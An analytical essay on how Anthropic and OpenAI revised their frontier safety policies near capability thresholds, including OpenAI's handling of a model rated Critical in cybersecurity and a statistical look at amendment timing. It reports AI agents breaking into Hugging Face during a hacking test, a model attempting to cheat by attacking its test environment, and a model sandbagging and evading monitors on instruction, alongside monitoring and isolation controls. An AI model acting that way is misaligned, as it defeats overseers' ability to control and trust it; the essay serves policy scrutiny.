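| Gain expected without AI tools | Gain needed in version 3.0 | In version 3.1 | In version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, because ordinary progress has slowed | 81x | 9x | 81x |
| 9x, as before | 81x | 81x | 81x |
| 20x, because of extra spending on chips | 81x | 400x | 400x |

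Under these assumptions, version 3.4 always uses the higher of the two earlier bars. The figures are only illustrative. Anthropic's earlier estimate of a thousandfold gain over two years would make the yearly gain roughly 32x and raise the bar from 81x to around 1,000x.

In the changelog to version 3.4, Anthropic said that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold. It argued that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate, but it admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

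The first row of the table supports Anthropic's account of what it intended. Version 3.0 also used a historical pace, so the case of AI restoring 9x would not have counted in February either, at least on the most natural reading. Version 3.1 departed from this, and Anthropic partly reversed the change three months later.

But the same case could be dangerous for reasons that the overall pace does not capture. If a shortage of chips caused the slowdown and then ended, ordinary progress would return to 9x, and AI that still doubled the pace would take it to 81x. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company could act early, but only if it expected the shortage to end. A model that doubles the pace of research would also be very useful to a thief with plenty of chips, even if its original owner had slowed down. Anthropic recommends that developers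 at this threshold protect their models from top-tier states.

### Did the July wording decide the result for Opus 5?

This threshold matters more than CB-2 because it determines which models count as "highly capable" and are therefore covered by Anthropic's remaining promises on delays and outside review. By making the threshold harder to reach, Anthropic also postponed those duties. It had already adopted many of the other measures as goals in its safety roadmap.

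The new wording probably did not change the result for Opus 5. Anthropic found the model comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and cleared it on the same two grounds. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI, and it judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic had cleared Mythos 5 in June, a month before the amendment, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that finding.

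However, Anthropic's evidence in June fits the July definition better than the one in force at the time. In its summary, Anthropic relied on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Mythos 5 scored above the historical trend, but by about as much as Mythos Preview had, and Anthropic thought this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. A comparison with the historical trend can show whether overall progress is speeding up, but not how fast progress would have been without AI, which was the only baseline in the policy in June. If progress without AI had been slowing, overall progress could have looked normal even while AI doubled its pace.

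As with CB-2, Anthropic seems to have changed the text to match what it was already doing. If so, it did not need the new wording to clear Opus 5, but it had followed the policy less closely in its earlier judgments than readers would have assumed.

### Testing each refinement for direction

It is hard to define a threshold accurately before any model is close to it. Few people would have worried about AI masking a slowdown in ordinary research until AI was doing a noticeable share of that research. Anthropic revised its definition in April after readers raised questions, and again in July after further discussion. A developer that refused to make such corrections would either judge its models by a definition it knew was wrong or quietly ignore that definition.

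However, corrections of honest mistakes should sometimes make a threshold easier to reach and sometimes harder. It is therefore reasonable to ask of each one which way it goes:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers is enough by itself (3.1) | Easier to reach |
| Comparison with progress without AI instead of the 2018–2024 pace (3.1) | Easier if ordinary progress slows, harder if it speeds up |
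| Harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough (3.3) | Easier |
| The model must replace a specialist, from start to finish (3.3) | Harder |
| Progress must also be double the fastest earlier pace (3.4) | Harder |
| Further acceleration must be likely (3.4) | Harder |

Outside the thresholds, Anthropic also tightened some requirements and loosened others. In version 3.2, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. In version 3.4, it committed to disclosing each redaction in a public report, as it had already done in the previous report. But it also stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to fully unredacted reports, and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also allowed a report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before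 publication.

This mixed record counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, but the changes did not matter equally for the models it was about to release. Accepting a less destructive weapon makes CB-2 easier to reach only for a model that can replace a leading specialist, and Anthropic has not found that any of its models can do this well enough. Requiring a model to replace a specialist, instead of only providing help, excluded the ability that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5 two weeks later.

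Judging the next model under both the old and new texts, and publishing both results, is a better check than counting changes. Mowshowitz hoped that Anthropic would say so if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he understood that this was not the case. The answer was much less certain for Mythos 5, but Anthropic's summary reported a result only under the new text. Judging the model under the old text too would have required few if any new tests, because the company had already assessed how much it could help a team of experts.

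## How did OpenAI change its framework as its models neared the limits?

OpenAI has amended its safety policy much less often than Anthropic has. It published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 on April 15, 2025, one day before it released o3 and o4-mini. It does not appear to have published another version since. Its model Astra reached the framework's highest danger level in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI released Astra under the 2025 text and said it would update the framework later.

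### A new test for safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It rated the model first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

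Suppose a model could teach someone with one introductory biology course to make a known pathogen. Without safeguards, it would have been rated High. If filters reduced its help until it was useful only to experts, it would have been rated Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

Both the old and new versions of OpenAI's framework let it release a highly capable model if the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards were applied.

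OpenAI made a larger change to how it decides whether the protections are good enough. In 2023 it planned to rerun the capability tests on the protected model, but in version 2 it called this approach "flawed." It now identifies each plausible route to severe harm, chooses safeguards for it, and decides how to measure them and what result they must achieve. This is probably a better method, because a model trained to refuse may score poorly on a weapons capability test and still help someone who has found the right jailbreak.

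But the old method produced a rating with a published definition, whereas the new one produces a judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has not published how much risk is allowed to remain.

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is an odd description of Medium, which was the limit for releasing a model. OpenAI had restated that limit only two months earlier, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The explanation is true in a narrower sense, since OpenAI had the same duties for a model rated Low before safeguards as for one rated Medium. The public still lost some warning, because it could no longer see models move from Low to Medium before they reached High.

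### What else became looser or tighter?

Version 2 also changed many individual rules:

| Subject | 2023 framework | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with limits on release | Outside the framework | Looser |
| A model that survives and copies itself without human help | Critical | A subject for research, with no limits attached yet | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A subject for research | Looser |
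| An expert uses the model to create a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High | Looser |
| Automated AI research | Critical if, for example, the model finds and confirms a way to double computing efficiency by itself | Critical if the model is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Looser |
| Retesting | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other occasions | When a new or updated deployment might plausibly reach a threshold | Mostly looser |
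| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards, as often as the Safety Advisory Group decides | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Looser |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Critical if the model can do it "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do it in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
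| A misaligned model used inside OpenAI | Evidence of alignment required at Critical | Safeguards also required at High in cybersecurity, before large-scale internal use | Tighter |

OpenAI also tightened other parts of the framework. It extended the framework to AI agents that only its employees use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It began to require a Safeguards Report that covers each route to harm and how well the protections address it. It started to plan for models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. In those cases, OpenAI would either find a way around the deception or assume a cautiously high score.

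Version 2 loosened the framework in more rows than it tightened, but the rows differ greatly in importance. The old wording made one of the two routes to Critical in cybersecurity nearly unreachable, because almost no model could ever have exploited "all software projects." The new wording brought that route within reach of a model that OpenAI built the following year. The protections against misalignment were also a real addition, though the critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that they applied only in cybersecurity.

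### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was High in persuasion if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent." OpenAI thought such a model could dramatically affect elections. A model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

For version 2, OpenAI adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. There must be a plausible route to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions across society. Instead of tracking persuasion under the framework, OpenAI would rely on its ban on political manipulation, its rules for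 how models behave, and its investigations of influence operations.

Several experts told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that makes tools against AI-generated fakes, said language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, thought OpenAI had ignored the danger to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. But an anonymous AI safety researcher found the decision reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to classify as harmful than help with a weapon.

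The researcher has a fair point about measurement. The example tests OpenAI gave in 2023 included checking whether a model's articles changed people's political beliefs and whether its messages raised donations to charity, but neither shows whether the model could swing an election. The definition of severe harm also excludes most political damage, since an election can be stolen without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

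The measures that replaced the persuasion category let OpenAI ban a campaign from using its model or shut down an influence operation, but only after release. Under the 2023 framework, a High rating would have held the model back until the company had reduced the risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems began to approach it.

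Because of regulation, OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026 and included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document on its legal duties. The Preparedness Framework still leaves it out.

### The change that OpenAI left off its list

In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow subject. The aim was to find the worst that someone determined to misuse a model could do with it.

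In version 2, OpenAI matches its testing methods to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of a method it would use "if the weights will be released." It still tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Removing refusals shows what the model can already do, while fine-tuning can also add new abilities.

Suppose a model must score 50 percent on a test of laboratory skills to count as High. It scores 40 percent with its refusals removed and 55 percent after extra training on laboratory manuals. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had strong evidence that the model was High. Under version 2, OpenAI could record the 40 percent score and apply no High safeguards if it kept the weights private and did not let customers fine-tune the model.

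By the day after publication, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had written that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. He was right about "quietly," because OpenAI's changelog omitted three of the reductions. It listed 12 changes, including the end of the persuasion category and less emphasis on safety drills. OpenAI called these "key changes," so it did not claim that the list was complete. The entry on testing mentions "more detail" about how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, but not that testing fine-tuned versions had become optional for most models. The list also left out the weaker promise on outside audits and the end of the rule on retesting after a doubling of effective compute.

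Goldman and Kahn reported no reply from OpenAI to Adler's criticism.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If customers cannot fine-tune a model, its score after fine-tuning measures an ability they cannot use. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights makes its earlier reports out of date. Fine-tuning a separate version for every kind of misuse also takes time, and OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the update followed reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance."

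This argument doesn't account for theft. A thief with the weights can fine-tune them freely, and a High rating requires OpenAI to apply its strongest published security controls. If OpenAI assumes during testing that nobody will steal a model, the model may be rated below High, and OpenAI would not have to apply those controls. The fine-tuning change therefore probably deserved a place on the list more than the safety drills did.

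### When may OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a rival?

The 2023 framework had no exception for competitors. The one in version 2 covers only the area of capability concerned, and it has four conditions:

- OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to.
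- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

In its announcement, OpenAI said the exception applies when a rival "releases" such a system. The framework's wording is "develop or release," so an unreleased model could also count, although outsiders would find it harder to check what OpenAI had confirmed.

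Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company had signaled that none of its safety promises was fixed. The conditions are stricter than these reactions suggest, especially the duty to announce an adjustment. But they protect the public less as rivals become more careless. If a competitor's filters stopped 30 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could in principle drop to 40 percent and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because anyone OpenAI failed to stop could already have gone to the competitor.

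OpenAI may also be able to respond to rivals without using the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards sufficiently minimize a risk, OpenAI has the group consider "the baseline risk from other deployments," including dangerous models from other companies and how well those models are protected. The group could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient because the danger already exists elsewhere. This would be an ordinary decision under the framework, so none of the four conditions would clearly apply, and the public would not necessarily hear about it.

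### Which of the old rules would have applied to o3?

The limits on releasing a model probably did not affect o3. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This statement presumably included o3, because OpenAI named it in the same document as an example of a model the framework covered and released it the next day. A model below High would have passed both the old limit and the new one.

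The testing rules, by contrast, apply to every frontier model, however capable it is. o3 was probably not as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, but the 2023 text still required OpenAI to rate it on persuasion and to test versions of it fine-tuned for misuse. From April 15, OpenAI no longer had to do either.

OpenAI must have done most of its o3 testing before April 15, while the old rules were in force. If it had not tested fine-tuned versions by then, it had arguably already missed a commitment, and the amendment only meant that it no longer had to test them before the release. If it had tested them, the amendment mattered only for later models.

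On February 7, 2025, 67 days before it published version 2, OpenAI wrote in its update on voluntary commitments that it was "actively working on a revised version" for later that year and would refine its risk thresholds and safeguards. This is good evidence that it planned the revision and did not invent it in response to the last tests of o3, but OpenAI revealed little about what would change. It listed persuasion among its current risk categories and did not hint that it might drop it. It also gave no specific date, so readers could not tell whether version 2 would come before or after o3.

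### Astra reaches the Critical level

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not made the update it expected to make before any model reached Critical, so its promise to "halt further development" until it had specified Critical safeguards was still in force.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analyzed which actions version 2 of the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that it guarantees no safety practice. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions under the framework and may accept any remaining risk, though the board can overrule those decisions.

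On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was already dealing with a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not one of the models involved.

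On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI had given Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. During this test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

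OpenAI could have avoided this finding. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI might have argued that its main published examples, which involved a browser and an operating system, were not yet many. The April 2025 amendment removed another possible objection, since under the 2023 wording the company could have pointed out that Astra had not been shown to break all software. Even under that wording, Astra might have qualified by the other route, which OpenAI left essentially unchanged: planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

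### What did OpenAI pause and add?

On August 7, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI gave more details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra had resumed under the new controls, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

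The main additions were:

- Isolation. OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, so that one break-in would not be enough for a model to get out.
- Monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff then cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to stop the work.
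- Alignment. OpenAI requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.
- Access. The public version of Astra refuses more requests, and only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also accepted that the restrictions would obstruct some legitimate security work.

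The framework was only part of the reason OpenAI paused work. The company linked the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have put it under pressure to act even without a published policy. Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated it. The pause on Astra work that lacked adequate controls is easier to attribute to the framework, because OpenAI announced it as a direct response to the possible Critical rating.

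### Did OpenAI halt development as it had promised?

The 2023 framework contains a hypothetical case much like this one. A new prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast that a model in training will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops developing the model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to High. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm this before the model becomes Critical. With Astra, OpenAI announced the risk only 27 days before release.

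| | 2023 framework | Version 2 | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| When precautions begin | When OpenAI forecasts or finds Critical risk | When OpenAI forecasts or finds Critical capability | When it could not rule out Critical capability |
| Further development | Only with safeguards that reduce the risk to High or lower | Halted until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards, then only if they sufficiently minimize the risk | Paused where controls were too weak, continued where they met the new requirements |
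| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to Medium or lower | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Released after OpenAI judged that they did |

On a strict reading of version 2, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard, but some training and testing continued in August. On August 28, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI also restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had been holding back.

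OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Version 2 doesn't say where OpenAI must specify its Critical safeguards, or in how much detail. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI had publicly described stronger controls and was applying them. Work that didn't meet those controls had stopped, which is close to what the halt was for. Before September 1, OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, and version 2 calls for additional safeguards, not a halt, when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level.

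The weakness of this defense is that OpenAI did not publish a Critical standard that others could use to check its decisions. For High models, version 2 has an appendix of required security practices, from limits on staff access to independent audits. The nearest equivalent for Critical is a short passage in OpenAI's September 1 post, which says that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These goals include no limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

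OpenAI therefore probably acted in the spirit of the rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether it met the rule's exact terms. They could have judged this more easily if OpenAI had published the standard first and then explained how Astra met it.

### Were the safeguards good enough for release?

OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." Its published results support this only in part. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 17 in every 200 attempts still succeeded. OpenAI has other protections, such as filters outside the model and account bans, so fewer attempts should succeed in practice.

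The evidence on misalignment was more encouraging in one respect. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as the agents in July had done. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never tried it.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to mention incriminating facts in its written reasoning. It could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when OpenAI told it to, and it sometimes got past the monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

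Astra's ability to evade monitors matters because monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added. Under Version 2, the suggested response to a High or Critical model that can undermine its safeguards is to require that the case for those safeguards hold up despite that ability. OpenAI answered that Astra evaded the monitors only when instructed to, and that it broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reason to worry less about Astra acting on its own initiative, but it relies on alignment to make up for a weakness in monitoring, which OpenAI had added in case alignment failed.

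Version 2 has no rule for weighing these results. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have faced the more definite question of whether an attacker could still get more than Medium help despite the safeguards. In cybersecurity, Medium meant roughly doubling a skilled hacker's speed at key tasks. OpenAI would still have answered that question largely with its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, also evaluated Astra's alignment, but OpenAI made the decision.

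### The update that has not arrived

OpenAI released Astra under version 2 of its framework. On September 1 it quoted the Critical threshold in essentially the 2025 wording, and the framework link in its *Path to Astra* led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI did not mention the exception for rivals in its announcements about Astra.

The press reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current text. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

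OpenAI tightened its practices further that fall. In November, it wrote that it believed in training frontier models without live internet access and now monitored all internal uses of models with tools. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Version 2 does not specifically require any of these measures. There is still no sign of a new version, so there is no new Critical clause to compare with the old one.

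So far, pressure has made OpenAI's conduct stricter but has not changed its written policy. This is better than loosening the policy to allow a release, but the new practices are easier to abandon than written commitments. If OpenAI wrote its rule on internet access into the framework and later removed it, outsiders could compare the two texts, and California law would require it to justify a material change. It can relax an internal practice without giving outsiders a text to compare or having to justify the change.

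When OpenAI publishes a new version, the Critical clause will be easy to misread. Once the company specifies its Critical safeguards, the promise to halt will no longer be needed and will probably disappear. One draft might replace it with "no Critical model may train with live internet access, and each run needs a safety case that outside experts have reviewed." Another could replace it with "Critical models require appropriate safeguards." Both remove the promise to halt, but the first would commit OpenAI to more than it did for Astra, while the second would let it do less.

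OpenAI has meanwhile begun to seek rules that would also bind its rivals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. OpenAI said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage from its pauses without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

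For the first limit, OpenAI wants the standard to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, and Astra had become harder to monitor. The proposal would set the limits partly by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that such scores are difficult to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

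## How much does the date of a change prove?

Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published version 2 of its framework one day before it released o3. Critics understandably noticed the dates. But a company that often releases models and revises its policy will sometimes do both within days of each other by coincidence. It may also have an honest reason to revise its rules just before a launch.

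### Sixteen amendments since 2024

The table shows the main amendments by five developers and the number of days from each amendment to the developer's next major release. A gap such as "28 or fewer" is an upper limit. Google DeepMind's dates come from its *Frontier Safety* page, which lists the versions of its framework. The Google DeepMind rows have no gap because none of the accounts discussed below reports that the company loosened its framework before a release.

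| Policy | Date | Next major release | Gap in days | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Oct 15, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | Mostly looser |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Feb 4, 2025 | | | Tighter, by press accounts |
| Anthropic 2.1 | Mar 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 52 | Both |
| OpenAI 2 | Apr 15, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 1 | Both, mostly looser |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | Looser |
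| xAI, first final version | Aug 20, 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | About 7 | Both, compared with its draft |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Sep 22, 2025 | | | Tighter, by its own account |
| xAI revision | Dec 30, 2025 | Grok 4.20 | 98 or fewer | Slightly tighter |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Feb 24, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 37 or more | Both, mostly looser |
| Anthropic 3.1 | Apr 2, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 28 or fewer | Both |
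| Meta 2 | Apr 8, 2026 | Muse Spark | 0 | Both, mostly tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Apr 17, 2026 | | | Mostly tighter |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Apr 29, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | Both, mostly looser |
| xAI revision | Jun 30, 2026 | Grok 4.6, if not an earlier model | 43 or fewer | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Jul 8, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 16 | Both |

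At least six of the 13 gaps are two weeks or shorter.

### How often would a random date look suspicious?

Suppose an amendment looks suspicious if it is made in the 14 days ending on a release date. If a developer has n releases in a year and these 14-day windows do not overlap, a randomly chosen date falls inside one with probability 14n/365. With non-overlapping 30-day windows, the probability is 30n/365.

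| Releases in a year | Chance of landing in a 14-day window | In a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% |
| 6 | 23% | 49% |
| 12 | 46% | 99% |

A developer with monthly releases can hardly amend its policy without doing so in the 30 days before one of them.

For Anthropic, the chance that a random date would fall in a 14-day launch window rose from 15 percent in April through June 2025 to 43 percent in May through July 2026. The company had one major launch in the first period, on May 22, and at least three in the second, on May 28, June 9 and July 24. The single window in 2025 covers 14 of 91 days. The three in 2026 cover 40 of 92 days, because the first two overlap by two days. With 30-day windows, the chance rises from 33 percent to 76 percent.

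Anthropic also had more to gain from a looser definition in May 2025, when a particular model was about to come under ASL-3 for the first time, than in the summer of 2026, when crossing a threshold no longer delayed most releases.

### Choosing the window after seeing the data

A 14-day window for judging whether a change is suspicious is arbitrary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy came 16 days before Claude Opus 5, so it looks suspicious with a 30-day window but not with a 14-day one. A critic who settles on "about three weeks" after looking at the dates has chosen a window that includes it.

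The choice of releases is just as flexible. xAI's August 2025 policy came about a week before Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Someone who excludes coding models could instead measure to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, for a gap of 30 days, or to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, for a gap of 89 days. If upgrades to existing models are also excluded, Anthropic's seven-day gap in October 2024 grows to about four months.

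A better test than a fixed window is how often a random date would fall at least as close to a release as the real one did. For the eight-day gap before Opus 4, 9 days out of 91 would have been at least as close, or 10 percent. In May through July 2026, the chance of a gap that short would have been 29 percent because there were three launches. For the 16-day gap before Opus 5, the chance was 50 percent.

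Even 10 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because people talk about the May 2025 amendment partly because its date looks bad. If 13 amendments had random dates, and each had a 10 percent chance of looking as bad as that one, there would be about a 75 percent chance that at least one did.

Testing all 13 gaps together is fairer, but the result depends on how often the developers released models. If each amendment had a 25 percent chance of coming within 14 days of a release, six or more would do so about 8 percent of the time. That falls to less than 1 percent at Anthropic's 2025 rate of 15 percent, but at its 2026 rate of 43 percent, we would expect about six. Amendments may well cluster before releases, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

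### Why honest revisions also come late

If amendments do cluster shortly before commitments would bind, their dates are not random. But honest revisions are not randomly dated either, so the clustering would not show that developers are evading their commitments.

A developer learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, because staff then run the tests, argue about what the results mean, and find cases that the wording handles badly. It also learns most about its safeguard requirements then, because somebody has to sign a report claiming that the company meets them. A developer that is honestly learning and one that is evading its commitments are therefore both likely to make changes shortly before a release.

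Some developers also publish a policy and a model together on purpose. On April 8, 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version of the company's framework, along with a safety report on Muse Spark, a model launched the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applies the new framework to the model, so Meta presumably had much of the framework's text before April 8.

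The publication date can be a poor guide to when a company decided on a change. Anthropic's staff could read drafts close to version 3.0 for at least three months before the public saw it. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave its staff a revised policy on reporting violations of its rules, and it made that policy public in March.

A company can also time a policy change for reasons unrelated to its models. xAI (2025) wrote its December 30 revision to comply with California's new AI law. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind had announced version 2.0 of its framework a week before an international AI summit in Paris.

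### What a late date is worth as evidence

The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a late change if the developer is evading ÷ chance of a late change if it is revising honestly

The odds of evasion after seeing the clue are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the clue barely changes the odds.

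The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose one in five loosenings of a safety policy is an evasion, so the odds of evasion start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that 80 percent of evasions come within 14 days of a release, and so do 50 percent of honest revisions, because the evidence for those revisions arrives around the time of the release. The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, so for a change made within those 14 days, the odds of evasion rise to 1.6 to 4, a probability of 29 percent. The late date is some evidence of evasion, but evasion is still much less likely than not.

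A common mistake is to compare evasions with random dates. At Anthropic's 2025 rate, only 15 percent of random dates would be late, so the ratio appears to be 80/15, or about 5.3, and the probability of evasion appears to rise to 57 percent. This comparison rules out coincidence reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out an honest change.

### What did the developer know?

Test results can be much stronger evidence than the date. Suppose a leaked memo shows what the company knew when it changed the rule. The table continues with invented numbers and the same starting probability of 20 percent.

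| What an outsider learns | Chance of this if evading | If revising honestly | Likelihood ratio | Probability of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change came within 14 days of a release | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| The company had results showing that its next model would cross the old line but not the new one | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
| The company had no relevant results on any coming model | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 3% |

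A developer can't easily tailor a rule to results it doesn't have, so the last row moves the estimate a lot. The middle row leaves the question open, because a result on the wrong side of the threshold may be what shows an honest developer that the threshold is in the wrong place. An outsider also shouldn't multiply the ratio for the date by the ratio for the results, since a company that changes its policy late is more likely to have results at all.

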